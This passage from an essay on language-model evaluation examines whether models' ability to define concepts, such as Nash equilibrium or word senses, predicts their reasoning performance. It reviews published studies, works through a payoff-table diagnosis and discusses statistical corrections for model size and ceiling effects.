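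Evaluators often can't see the probabilities a commercial model assigns to arbitrary text, but they can get much of the same information by checking which likely misreading best fits the model's written answers.

### Having the definition and not using it

A model can be able to find a rule and to follow it, but seldom do both unless the prompt tells it to. In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) gave models five pairs of numbers produced by a rule such as *y* = 20*x* − 13, then a new value of *x*. GPT-4-turbo predicted the right *y* only 30% of the time. When the researchers asked it to propose five rules and selected the best, it found the right one very consistently. When they supplied the rule, its accuracy rose to 96%.

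Supplying a definition is a natural test of whether a model failed because it wasn't using one. The results are harder to interpret in tasks with words. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) asked four models to sort texts into categories, with and without expert definitions of the categories. In one dataset, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 means perfect sorting and 0 is no better than guessing.

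| Model | Sentence pairs, without → with | Mental health posts, without → with | Hate speech, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.86 → 0.80 | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.33 → 0.36 |
| Llama 3 | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.16 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| Phi-3 | 0.48 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.12 |

The definitions made every model worse on the sentence-pair task and better on the hate-speech task. They made little difference on a fourth dataset, about fact-checking. The researchers suggest that definitions interfere when models already know a task well, and that models depend on them more in specialised fields.

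However, many of these differences may be noise. The study reports results with correct definitions in three places, and they differ. Mistral's score on sentence pairs is 0.51, 0.40 or 0.32, depending on the experiment, and GPT-4's score on mental health posts ranges from 0.35 to 0.46. Unless the prompts differed in some way that matters, a change of 0.1 means little here.

If adding a definition to the prompt doesn't change the score, the model may have ignored it or may already have been using the same one. Testing wrong definitions helps to distinguish these cases, because a model that uses the definitions in the prompt should then give different answers. Mohammadi and colleagues swapped the definitions among the labels in every possible way, so that "neutral" might come with the definition of "contradiction". GPT-4's score on sentence pairs fell from 0.83 to an average of 0.74.

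The size of this drop suggests that GPT-4 mostly kept to the usual meanings, although the researchers conclude from such drops that models generally give priority to the definition in the prompt. They appear to have scored the answers against the original labels, since they describe an answer that follows a swapped definition as a misclassification. On that scoring, a model that sorted as well as GPT-4 and always followed the swapped definitions would have averaged about −0.17. A score of 0.74 would be expected if GPT-4 followed them on roughly 9% of the questions and otherwise kept to the usual meanings. By the same rough calculation, it followed them about half the time on the mental health posts, where its score fell from 0.35 to 0.17. This supports the idea that models rely more on definitions in less familiar fields.

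GPT-4 also scored 0.83 whether the definitions were correct or slightly wrong. One of the slightly wrong definitions described entailment as a relationship in which the second sentence is *possibly* true. Taken literally, that covers most neutral pairs too, so GPT-4 must have been relying on its own understanding of the word. It declined to answer when the definitions were completely wrong but, oddly, did answer when they were swapped, even though swapping makes them just as wrong.

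An evaluator should run three versions of the task: one with no definition, one with a correct definition, and one with a wrong definition that leads to different answers. The model should write the correct definition itself, because a textbook definition might teach it something new. If its own definition helps, the model already had the knowledge and wasn't using it.

### When a definition isn't what the model lacks

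Phelps and colleagues found a more encouraging effect in small models. The larger models they tested usually defined idioms well in their reasoning, but the smallest often got them wrong. The researchers therefore had a model with 32 billion parameters define each idiom, and added its definitions to the prompts of three smaller models. All four models were reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The scores below are macro F1. F1 combines the share of a category's cases that the model finds with the share of its finds that are right, and macro F1 is the average across categories. The maximum is 1.

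| Model | FLUTE, without → with definition | DICE, without → with definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.577 → 0.663 | 0.499 → 0.487 |
| 7B | 0.812 → 0.864 | 0.462 → 0.461 |
| 14B | 0.929 → 0.908 | 0.863 → 0.842 |

On FLUTE, the two smallest models gained 0.069 on average. None of the other changes was statistically significant. The difference between the datasets makes sense because FLUTE's task is closer to defining an idiom: the model judges whether a sentence containing the idiom agrees with a paraphrase. In DICE, the model judges whether an expression is figurative or literal in a particular sentence, and the wording is the same in both senses. Knowing that "play with fire" can mean taking a risk doesn't show whether a given sentence uses it literally.

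The small models' poor scores on FLUTE seem to come mainly from their mathematical training, not from a lack of definitions. They descend from ordinary Qwen2.5 models through a version trained heavily on mathematics, and the ordinary models scored 0.849 and 0.921 without definitions. Supplying definitions recovered part of the loss, so a definition can raise a score without addressing the original cause of the failure.

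The manual analysis also found that the larger models defined the expressions well whether or not they classified them correctly. Their reasoning from the definition and the sentence to a classification varied more in quality. Asking more questions about meaning would not have revealed this reasoning problem.

### Stating a principle and acting on it in the same case

Average scores can hide which answers went wrong. If a model states the right principle in a quarter of its answers and acts correctly in a quarter, it may do both in the same answers or in entirely different ones.

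*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) is based on Harold Hotelling's 1929 model, in which sellers compete by choosing where to locate and what to charge, and customers pay the price plus a cost for the distance they travel. Three of the eight questions require the language model to infer something hidden, such as the location and price of an unseen rival café from only six days of its own café's sales. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer to these three questions identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly.

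Singh tested GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini under several kinds of prompt. One prompt made the model state general principles and derive predictions from them before deciding. Under this prompt, GPT-5-mini identified the right principle in 25.9% of answers and executed correctly in 25.9%. Singh writes that the gap between stating and acting dropped to zero, but the results table lists a gap of 14.8% for the same condition.

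Singh doesn't define the gap, but it can't be the difference between the two rates, which is zero here and doesn't match the table in other conditions either. All ten gaps in the table do fit a count of answers that stated the right principle without acting on it. There were 27 answers per condition (three questions in three wordings, three times each), so the percentages convert to whole numbers:

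| GPT-5-mini, principles first | Acted correctly | Did not act correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the right principle | 3 | 4 |
| Did not state it | 4 | 16 |

On this reading, a large gap remains between stating the right principle and acting on it. GPT-5-mini stated the right principle in seven cases but failed to act on it in four of them. It also acted correctly in seven cases, but in four of those it hadn't stated the right principle.

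The same conversion works for the other prompts. Across all five conditions, GPT-5-mini acted correctly in 8 of the 36 answers that stated the right principle (22%) and 12 of the 99 that didn't (12%). It may therefore have acted correctly somewhat more often when it stated the principle, but a difference this size could easily be chance, especially with only three questions. GPT-4.1-mini stated the right principle in 37 of its 135 answers and acted correctly in one.

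The study also tests a simple remedy, making a model state its principles before it answers. This raised GPT-5-mini's average over all eight questions by 0.31 on a ten-point scale and lowered GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.40. Singh thinks a reasoning model can use the extra structure, while a standard model only has more to do. But the comparison includes only one model of each kind, so many other differences between them could be responsible.

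### Carrying out the steps

A model that understands a task's concepts and uses the right procedure can still fail, because small error rates add up over several steps. The four-cell game takes four comparisons, so a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will get all four right only 81% of the time. With three actions per player, the game takes 12 comparisons and the figure falls to 54%.

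The direct test is to ask the model for one step at a time. For example, answering "Column plays Right. Row gets 4 from Up and 3 from Down. Which is better for Row?" requires no knowledge of equilibria. If the model gets such questions right but the whole game wrong, it has trouble choosing the steps or combining their results.

A less direct test is to supply a full written procedure. In *From Execution to Capability*, Dong, Zhao and Xu (2026) had a model write general advice on scientific programming, based on another model's successes and failures. They then gave the same advice to two models and tested them on 80 problems divided into 338 steps. Qwen3.6-27B solved 12 problems without the advice and 17 with it. Qwen3.5-9B solved 7 either way, and its accuracy on individual steps fell by 0.3 percentage points with the advice.

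Dong and colleagues interpret this as a gap between having a procedure and being able to carry it out. The advice must have been useful, since it helped the larger model. But the evidence consists of only five extra problems, and the smaller model may have failed to recognise when the advice applied rather than failed to follow it. The researchers acknowledge that comparing two differently trained models doesn't isolate the cause.

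They also tried passing on the advice through worked examples. The 27B model used the advice to write solutions, and the researchers trained the 9B model on them. The 9B model then solved 16 problems without seeing the advice, compared with 11 after training on solutions the 27B model had written without it. Worked examples therefore seem to have helped where general instructions didn't, although on the 30 problems not used in development, the difference was only three solved versus two.

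Scoring each step separately also reveals steps that a fluent answer leaves out. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tested whether models could reconstruct the decision procedures of well-known investors. Warren Buffett's checklist, for instance, has six stages, and a company outside the fields he understands should fail at the first, however cheap its shares are. Claude scored 0.932 on a composite measure, while the best models scored only about 0.77 on a stricter measure that checked each stage. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the two scales aren't directly comparable. But if a model had an independent 77% chance of getting each stage right, it would get all six right only about 21% of the time.

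### Difficulties caused by the answer format

The answer format can add what Messick calls "irrelevant difficulty". Developmental psychologists face the same problem when they test children, and call a test's extra requirements "task demands". For example, infants of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names, long before they can name anything themselves.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for the same effect in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one pair of tests, a model either had to write the answer to a problem or only had to assign the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. One problem was to find the price of a coat when a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. In the other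 pair, the researchers either asked the model a question about language, such as which of two sentences is more grammatical, or compared the probabilities it assigned to the sentences.

Models generally did better on the less demanding version. The difference tended to be smaller for larger models, and it also shrank over the course of training for one model, OLMo 7B. The researchers conclude that demanding formats hide the abilities of weak models in particular.

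Guessing could produce part of this pattern in the tests with written answers. A model that can't work out the price of the coat will choose $1.50 over $3 about half the time, but will almost never write $1.50. The choice format will therefore make models look more capable than they are, especially the weakest ones. The researchers didn't correct for this. Their grammar results are better evidence because guessing gives 50% in both formats, though the link with model size was only just statistically significant there.

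An earlier study of six models, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023), has a good example of the difference. After "The keys to the cabinet", one can directly compare the probabilities the model gives to "are" and "is". One can also quote the words to the model and ask which word should come next, but then the model must understand the question and report on its own prediction. The direct comparison usually gave equal or better results. Hu and Levy conclude that failing the prompted version isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

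These models are old, and most had little or no training in answering questions, so the effect is probably smaller in current assistants. Research still finds it, though. Laubrock's classifiers detected information about negated statements inside models that answered poorly, and o3 did far better on grid puzzles when they were given as text rather than as images.

The answer format may also be part of the reason GPT-4.1-mini got only one action right in the café study. Singh required every answer in a long structured form with many fields, and the prompt that asked for principles first put this form inside another one. The study had no version with plain-prose answers, so we can't tell how much the format lowered the model's score.

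An evaluator can test whether the answer format explains the disagreement by asking for the same answer in two or three formats and correcting the scores for guessing. Asking an easy question in the original format also helps. For example, if the model can't report the row player's payoff at (Up, Right) in the required format, its failure to report an equilibrium in that format is very weak evidence that it can't find one.

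### Doing the task without being able to define it

People often show the opposite disagreement, where they do well on the task but score low on definitions. Children, for example, recognise well-formed sentences long before they can state a rule of grammar.

Liu and colleagues found something similar in GPT-3.5-turbo. In the task with number pairs, they checked whether the model tended to state the right rule when it predicted the right number. The correlation was 0.0013, so knowing that the model had stated the right rule didn't help predict whether its number was right. They couldn't calculate this for GPT-4-turbo because the rules it settled on were too consistently correct.

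With 200 test questions, the researchers could easily have missed a true correlation of about 0.1. The model could also have gotten some answers right without using any rule. The researchers drew the examples and the test value at random from the whole numbers between −20 and 20. If they allowed repeats, about 12% of the test values would already have appeared among the five examples, and the model could have copied the answer.

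They repeated the comparison with an invented language in which "lug" means blue and "bluf" is an instruction to repeat a word. Models that gave the right meaning for a word were hardly more likely to translate sentences containing it correctly. GPT-4-turbo translated better with rules it had written itself, some of them wrong, than with the true grammar. In a third task, translating to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, there was a small positive relation between describing the language correctly and translating it correctly.

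When a model performs well without a good definition, an evaluator should first look for shortcuts, for example by moving the equilibrium around the table so that always picking the same cell doesn't work. If the model still does well on new tables, the definition score understates what it can do. The model may only have trouble writing definitions, in which case it should still recognise the right one among similar wrong ones. If it can't do that either, it has a method that it can't describe. That limits its use as a tutor, which has to explain things, but doesn't matter if it only has to solve games.

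### Diagnosing a failure in the game

Suppose a small model defines best response, strict dominance and Nash equilibrium correctly, but answers (Down, Right) for the example game. It may be choosing the outcome that suits both players best. A less obvious explanation is that it treats the first number in each cell as *Column's* payoff, which would make (Down, Right) the only equilibrium. Each player would then get 3 there and only 1 from switching alone, Row to Up or Column to Left.

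The example game can't separate these explanations, but this one can:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Down | 5, 2 | 3, 5 |

| Answer | What would lead to it |
|---|---|
| (Up, Right) | Finding the equilibrium |
| (Down, Right) | Looking for the highest total payoff |
| (Down, Left) | Taking the first number as Column's payoff, or looking for Row's highest payoff |
| (Up, Left) | Always picking the top-left cell |
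| None | Requiring both players to have a dominant strategy |

A program can generate 20 tables of this kind, making sure that the two explanations for (Down, Left) also come apart in some of them. The evaluator then runs the same tables under several prompts. Suppose the results are these:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 6 of 20 tables |
| With the model's own definition of an equilibrium added | 7 of 20 |
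| With a definition of "haiku" added | 6 of 20 |
| With the four cells offered as options | 7 of 20 |
| With the sentence "The first number in each cell is Row's payoff" | 17 of 20 |
| Single comparisons, with the payoffs written out in words | 78 of 80 comparisons |

The model had mistaken what the table represents. Twelve of its 14 wrong answers to the original prompt match what it would give if it swapped the two payoffs, and a single sentence about the payoffs fixed most of them. The three remaining errors are probably slips, since a model that gets 97.5% of comparisons right should get all four right in about 90% of tables, or 18 of 20. The model's own definition didn't help, so the main problem wasn't that it had neglected the definition. The answer format wasn't the main problem either.

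If adding the model's own definition had raised the score to 17 and adding the haiku definition had not, the explanation would have been that the model had the knowledge but didn't use it. The haiku definition is a control, because any extra text might change the answers. If the model had got only 60 of the 80 comparisons right, slips alone would explain the original score. At that rate, the chance of getting all four comparisons in a table right is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, which gives about six tables in 20.

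Small differences between versions don't support any diagnosis. With 20 tables, getting seven right instead of six means practically nothing, and even nine instead of six could easily be chance. Running every version on the same tables helps, because the evaluator can count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

In this case, none of the definition test's questions about best responses, dominance or equilibria required the model to read a payoff table. Adding the question "What does Column get at (Down, Left)?" would have revealed the mistake, because the model would have answered 5 instead of 2.

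## Whether definition scores predict performance on reasoning tasks

The misread payoff table shows that a model can score well on definitions and still do badly on a task, but not how often this happens. To predict task results from definition scores, an evaluator needs to know how the two correlate across many models or concepts.

These are separate questions. Someone choosing between models wants to know whether the models that define better also reason better. Someone who already uses a model wants to know whether it reasons better on the concepts it defines better, because that would show which topics to trust it with. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the other. Suppose two models define the same 100 concepts and attempt one use task for each:

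| | Defined correctly | Use task right | Defined wrongly | Use task right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Weak model | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Both together | 150 | 102 (68%) | 50 | 28 (56%) |

The strong model is better both at defining concepts and at the reasoning tasks, so definition scores rank the two models correctly. But neither model reasons any better about the concepts it defined correctly than about the ones it got wrong. When the two models' results are pooled, a correct definition seems to raise accuracy from 56% to 68%, but only because most of the wrong definitions came from the weak model.

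Almost all the published correlations compare models. There is less evidence on whether a given model performs better on the concepts it defines correctly, and most of it is discouraging. In the number-pair experiment by Liu, Neubig and Andreas, knowing that GPT-3.5-turbo had stated the right rule didn't help predict its answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the association between self-consistency and medical mistakes disappeared when they compared concepts within each model. In the potemkin benchmark, 94.2% of the definitions were correct, which leaves too few wrong ones to answer the question.

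### Naming things from their descriptions

A reverse-dictionary test asks for the name that fits a description, such as "crepe" for "a small very thin pancake". In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave this kind of test to 15 open models with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 24 descriptions with their answers, followed by a new description. The 1,854 things to name were all concrete objects, and scores ranged from 46.5% for Pythia 1.4B to 78.3% for Llama 2 13B.

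The researchers compared these scores with average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly of commonsense and school science. In one question, the model has to choose where a bald eagle is safe, and the right option is "wildlife refuge". Models that named more objects also scored higher on the benchmarks. The researchers call the correlation significant but don't state its size in the text. Larger models also named more objects (rank correlation 0.76), so the result may only show that larger models do better on both.

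Xu and colleagues also gave the models two grammar tests, and the models that named more objects didn't do noticeably better on them. They conclude that the link between naming objects and reasoning isn't a by-product of powerful models being good at everything.

That argument would be stronger if the grammar scores had differed more. On one of the two tests, 13 of the 15 models scored between 75.7% and 81.1%, and the other two, both trained only on web text, scored about 20%. When nearly all the models do equally well on a test, their scores can't correlate strongly with anything. Among the 13, the rank correlation between naming and grammar scores is about 0.36, but with so few models, the true value could be anywhere from slightly negative to above 0.7.

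The study also tried to test whether the correlation is causal. The researchers put reverse-dictionary examples in the prompt and then asked questions with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a sport that requires a lot of equipment." With 24 examples, the score of Llama 2 13B rose from 16.3 to 31.1 out of 100. The examples may have taught the model to give short answers, since without them it often named a sport and then rambled about it, and with them it answered "golf" or "tennis". The researchers could have tested this with equally short pairs that involve no definitions, such as the repeated-word pairs they used in another experiment. They don't claim that reverse-dictionary examples work better than other prompts designed for the task.

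In a later, larger study, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 67 open models. Llama 3 70B did best at naming objects, with 89.5%. The study reports two high rank correlations, 0.870 and 0.831, but these are correlations with the similarity between a model's internal representations and those of Llama 3 70B, not correlations between definition scores and reasoning.

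To measure this similarity, the researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it named an object. They calculated how similar the activity was for every pair of objects (a hedgehog might be close to a porcupine and far from a pancake), then compared each model's ranking of the pairs with Llama 3 70B's. Models that resembled Llama 3 70B more closely named more objects (correlation 0.870) and had higher average accuracy on benchmarks of language understanding and reasoning (0.831). For individual benchmarks, the correlation ranged from 0.693 on CommonsenseQA to 0.856 on the harder set of ARC science questions.

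Since both scores follow the same internal measure so closely, naming and reasoning almost certainly correlate across these models. That correlation is hard to interpret because about half of the "models" are snapshots of three models, saved at different points in training. The earliest is a version of Pythia 6.9B that had read 0.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), less than 0.2% of its eventual training text. Such an early version will be bad at naming objects, bad at reasoning and unlike Llama 3 70B. Any two abilities that improve with training will correlate in a sample like this. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate text normally.

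Reasoning benchmarks may also measure abilities other than reasoning. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for each of ten abilities, such as deduction or factual recall. For one ability at a time, they set about 1% of the weights in the relevant layers to zero and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy the model lost on each benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the largest losses came from removing the weights for factual recall and for understanding how the things in a passage are related. The weights for quantitative reasoning mattered only moderately. On LogiQA, a logical reasoning benchmark, deduction also contributed only modestly. A definition test could therefore predict the score on a "reasoning" benchmark because both depend on remembered facts. This is less of a concern for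 payoff tables, because a program can generate new ones.

### Explaining a topic and answering questions about it

Reverse-dictionary tests ask for a single word. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, start from a full explanation instead. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The model explains a concept in detail.
2. From the explanation, it writes multiple-choice questions and their answers.
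3. It answers the questions without seeing the explanation.

They took 20 concepts from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Each concept had 20 questions, made up of five originals and three paraphrases of each. They ran the procedure on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 405B and o1-preview.

Accuracy on the self-written questions correlated at 0.361 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro (p = 0.003). The researchers suggest that the procedure could therefore rank models without an outside test set. That correlation accounts for only 13% of the variation. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, the procedure would order a random pair of results correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It ranked o1-preview, a model built for reasoning, below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

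The correlation also mixes the two questions. With only five models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be significant, so the p-value must come from treating each model's result in each subject as a separate case. The 0.361 may partly reflect differences between models and partly differences between subjects, since some subjects are harder for every model. Calculating a separate correlation for each model across the 14 subjects would be easy and would come close to answering the question about concepts.

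Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro put more weight on another finding, that models write detailed explanations and then do poorly on questions about them. Accuracy on these questions was lower than on MMLU-Pro, and it dropped most in subjects where the models had done well, such as biology and psychology. The researchers take this as a sign that the models understand the material less deeply than their explanations suggest.

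The gap is hard to interpret because the procedure doesn't grade the model's explanations. The researchers acknowledge that a low score could come from a wrong explanation, an ambiguous question, or a wrong answer in the model's own key. As with the other self-checks, a model can also pass by making the same mistake twice. Larger drops in easy subjects are expected when two tests correlate weakly, because the highest scores on one will usually be closer to average on the other. With a correlation of 0.361, a result one standard deviation above average on MMLU-Pro should be only about a third of a standard deviation above average on the self-written questions.

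### From a definition to an example and back

*SemBench* (Zubillaga, Perez et al., 2026) reports much higher correlations. Its test uses words with several meanings, such as "equilibrium", which can mean a balance of forces or a calm state of mind. The language model receives one definition, say the calm state of mind, and writes a sentence using the word in that sense, such as "It took her an hour to recover her equilibrium." It then has to define the word again from that sentence alone. An encoder, a model that produces embeddings, compares the new definition with the dictionary's definitions of the original sense and of another sense. The language model gets the item right if its new definition is closer to the original sense's definition.

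This design is attractive because it combines a definition with a use and needs only a dictionary. The researchers tested 12 open models on 1,000 items per language. They compared the results with those from Word-in-Context, an established test where the model must tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| | Rank correlation with Word-in-Context |
|---|---|
| English, starting from a definition | 0.930 |
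| English, starting from a dictionary's example sentence | 0.911 |
| Spanish | 0.765 |
| Basque | 0.657 |

The lower figure for Basque is weak evidence about the method. The models scored between 50% and 57% on the Basque version of Word-in-Context, where guessing gives 50%, so the reference ranking was partly random. Latxa 70B, a model adapted to Basque, led the new test by almost eight points but came second on Word-in-Context. Zubillaga and colleagues reasonably suspect that the new test's ranking is more accurate here.

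The high figures for English have a different problem. For each Word-in-Context question, the model wrote a definition of the word as used in each sentence, and an encoder compared the two definitions. The researchers counted the answer as "same" if the similarity was above 0.5, rather than asking the model to choose "same" or "different". They used the same encoder in both tests, so both rankings depend on how well a model writes definitions and how well this encoder captures their meaning. A model that understands the words well but defines them in an unusual style could do badly on both tests.

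Psychologists call this shared method variance, and it can raise a correlation even when the two tests are meant to measure different things. The size of the effect here is unknown, but the researchers could estimate it with little extra work by having the models answer the Word-in-Context questions directly or by scoring one of the tests with another encoder.

Even without this problem, Word-in-Context tests word meaning, so the 0.930 is evidence that two ways of testing meaning agree. It doesn't show whether either one predicts success at reasoning.

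### Correcting for model size

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so size is the obvious common cause of good definitions and good reasoning. The usual correction is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores would go together among models of the same size. If *r*(dt) is the correlation between definition and task scores, and *r*(ds) and *r*(ts) are their correlations with size, it is

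[*r*(dt) − *r*(ds) × *r*(ts)] / √([1 − *r*(ds)²] × [1 − *r*(ts)²]).

None of the studies above gives all three correlations for a definition test and a reasoning test, but a study of broader abilities can illustrate the calculation. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They used factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. They found three, which they call comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

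Comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51. The logarithm of model size had a correlation of 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning. The partial correlation is therefore

(0.51 − 0.70 × 0.51) / √(0.51 × 0.74) ≈ 0.25.

About half of the original correlation disappears. With 29 models, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.57, so the true value could be zero. An evaluator would need around 125 models to detect a partial correlation of 0.25 reliably, and models from the same developer are hardly independent.

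This only illustrates the method, because the comprehension factor isn't a definition test. Its tasks include summarising BBC articles and answering questions about a film script. Burnell and colleagues also warn that their sample is small and that the three-factor model fits the data rather poorly. But correcting for size could be even more important for definitions. In the 2025 reverse-dictionary study, size had a rank correlation of 0.915 with the number of objects named, so 84% of the variation in the models' ranks is shared with size. Only the other 16% could predict anything that size doesn't.

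Model size does not explain every correlation. The scores Zubillaga and colleagues published for 12 models allow the same calculation for English. Size has a rank correlation of 0.66 with their test and 0.80 with Word-in-Context, but correcting for it lowers the correlation between the two tests only from 0.930 to about 0.89. That makes sense if much of the agreement comes from the tests' shared method, which a correction for size can't remove.

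Developers rarely publish the size of commercial models, and correcting for size leaves out other factors that can improve both definitions and reasoning, such as better training data. In the analysis by Burnell and colleagues, training a model to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning (0.44) and, less clearly, with better comprehension (0.23). Instead of size, an evaluator can correct for a model's score on a broad benchmark or on defining terms from an unrelated field, such as verse forms.

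### The ceiling effect

Differences in model size can make the correlation between definition scores and reasoning performance look too strong, while a ceiling effect, in which nearly every model scores close to the maximum, makes it look too weak.

Suppose definition scores and task scores have a true correlation of 0.7 across a wide range of models. An evaluator then tests only the best of them, whose definition scores are so similar that their standard deviation is 30% of the original. If *r* is the full correlation and *u* is the share of the spread that remains, the expected correlation is

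*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²) = 0.21 / √(0.51 + 0.044) ≈ 0.28.

A one-point difference in definition score still goes with the same difference in task results as before, but the models now differ so little in their definitions that other influences on task results obscure the relation. Fourteen models would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.7, but detecting one of 0.28 takes almost 100. Finding no significant correlation among ten leading models is therefore little evidence that definition scores and performance are unrelated.

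The formula assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter everywhere, and it describes what happens when the sample leaves out the weaker models. Easy questions cause a related problem, because chance then accounts for more of the remaining differences between models' scores. With 32 concepts and an accuracy of about 94%, the choice of concepts alone gives a model's score a standard deviation of about four points. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of two points, chance accounts for about 80% of the variance in their scores. A true correlation of 0.7 would then appear as about 0.3, even if the task scores were perfectly accurate.

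Adding models won't help much if they all score 94% or above, but harder questions will. Llama 3 70B named 89.5% of the concrete objects in the 2025 study, but only 71.6% of a wider set of 21,402 words that included verbs and abstract terms. SemBench can make its items harder by comparing the model's definition with the most similar of the word's other senses instead of the least similar. This lowered the top English score from 96.9% to 91.3% and the lowest from 75.5% to 60.8%, so the gap grew from 21 to 30 points. For the game theory concepts, answer options that are closer in meaning or harder terms such as "trembling-hand perfect equilibrium" should have a similar effect.

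The two corrections work in opposite directions, so an evaluator can't assume that a published correlation is too high or too low. The 67 models in the reverse-dictionary study range from barely trained to strong, which avoids the ceiling effect but means that differences in general ability could drive much of the correlation. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the leading models of late 2026, which would reduce the influence of general ability but run into the ceiling effect.

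### Cheaper ways to predict failure

Definition scores also need to be compared with other predictors of performance. The easiest to obtain is the model's own assessment of how it did. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task, from coding to moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, including how much effort the task took, how able it was to do the task and how well it understood the task.

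The researchers measured how well each rating separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best predictor was usually effort or ability, not confidence. On tasks of standard difficulty, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 points for commercial models and 8.4 for open ones. On hard tasks, it did so by 6.7 and 8.9 points. Effort was most useful on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better on tasks that mainly required recall.

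If the same holds for games, a model that reports high effort on a payoff table is more likely to have got it wrong. The rating takes one extra line of output and is specific to that table. A definition of "Nash equilibrium" is the same for every table, so it can't be used to predict which tables the model will fail on. It might still help predict which *concepts* the model will fail on, but the study included no definition questions, so there is no direct comparison.

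Scores on a few practice items are the other obvious alternative to definition scores for predicting performance. In the potemkin study, four such items were a useful addition to the definition. If five practice tables predict performance on the next hundred better than three definitions do, an evaluator who can generate tables has little reason to use definitions for prediction.

### Measuring what definitions add

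A fair test of definition scores is whether they improve a prediction that already uses information that is easier to get. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested their ratings this way. They first predicted failure from confidence alone, then added one rating at a time and measured how much the prediction's fit to the results improved. Adding effort improved the fit most on average, especially for open models. Averaging all the ratings gave worse predictions than using confidence alone, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that simply adding a definition score to the others will help.

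For definitions, the better question to start with is the one about concepts. New concepts are easy to find, while there are only so many independent models. A study could look like this:

1. Choose about 60 concepts that the models define wrongly perhaps a third of the time. Game theory has plenty, and a program can mark many of the use tasks.
2. Have ten models define each concept. Then, in separate conversations, give each model two practice tasks and ten test tasks per concept.
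3. Before each set of test tasks, ask the model to rate its ability and the effort it expects to need.
4. Predict success on the test tasks without the definitions, then with them.

The prediction can use a logistic regression, which adds up influences on the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

log-odds of success = model + concept + *a* × practice score + *b* × self-ratings + *d* × definition.

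"Definition" is 1 if the model defined the concept correctly and 0 if it didn't. The "model" term allows for some models being better at everything, which removes the false association in the table of two models above. The "concept" term allows for some concepts being easier both to define and to use. *d* then measures the advantage of a correct definition for a given model and a concept of given difficulty, beyond what the practice tasks and self-ratings already show. If *d* is 0.4, a correct definition goes with a rise in the chance of success from 50% to about 60%. If *d* is close to zero, the definitions don't improve the forecast, although they may still help diagnose failures.

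This design would produce 600 pairs of a model and a concept, about 200 of them with a wrong definition. The ten test tasks for a pair aren't independent, so the evaluator should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole concepts and, separately, whole models. The evaluator should also check that the improvement appears on concepts that weren't used to fit the regression, because an extra predictor almost always improves the fit to the data used to fit it. The regression has no "concept" term for a new concept, so the evaluator can substitute the other models' average success on that concept.

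The evaluator can check the regression with a placebo test, replacing each definition result with the same model's result on another concept of similar difficulty. For example, the model's result for defining "Pareto efficiency" could replace its result for defining "Nash equilibrium". The coefficient *d* should then drop to about zero. If it doesn't, the definition score still reflects something general, such as a model's overall strength in game theory. The evaluator could use such a score to choose a model for game theory, but not to decide which of the model's answers about equilibria to check.
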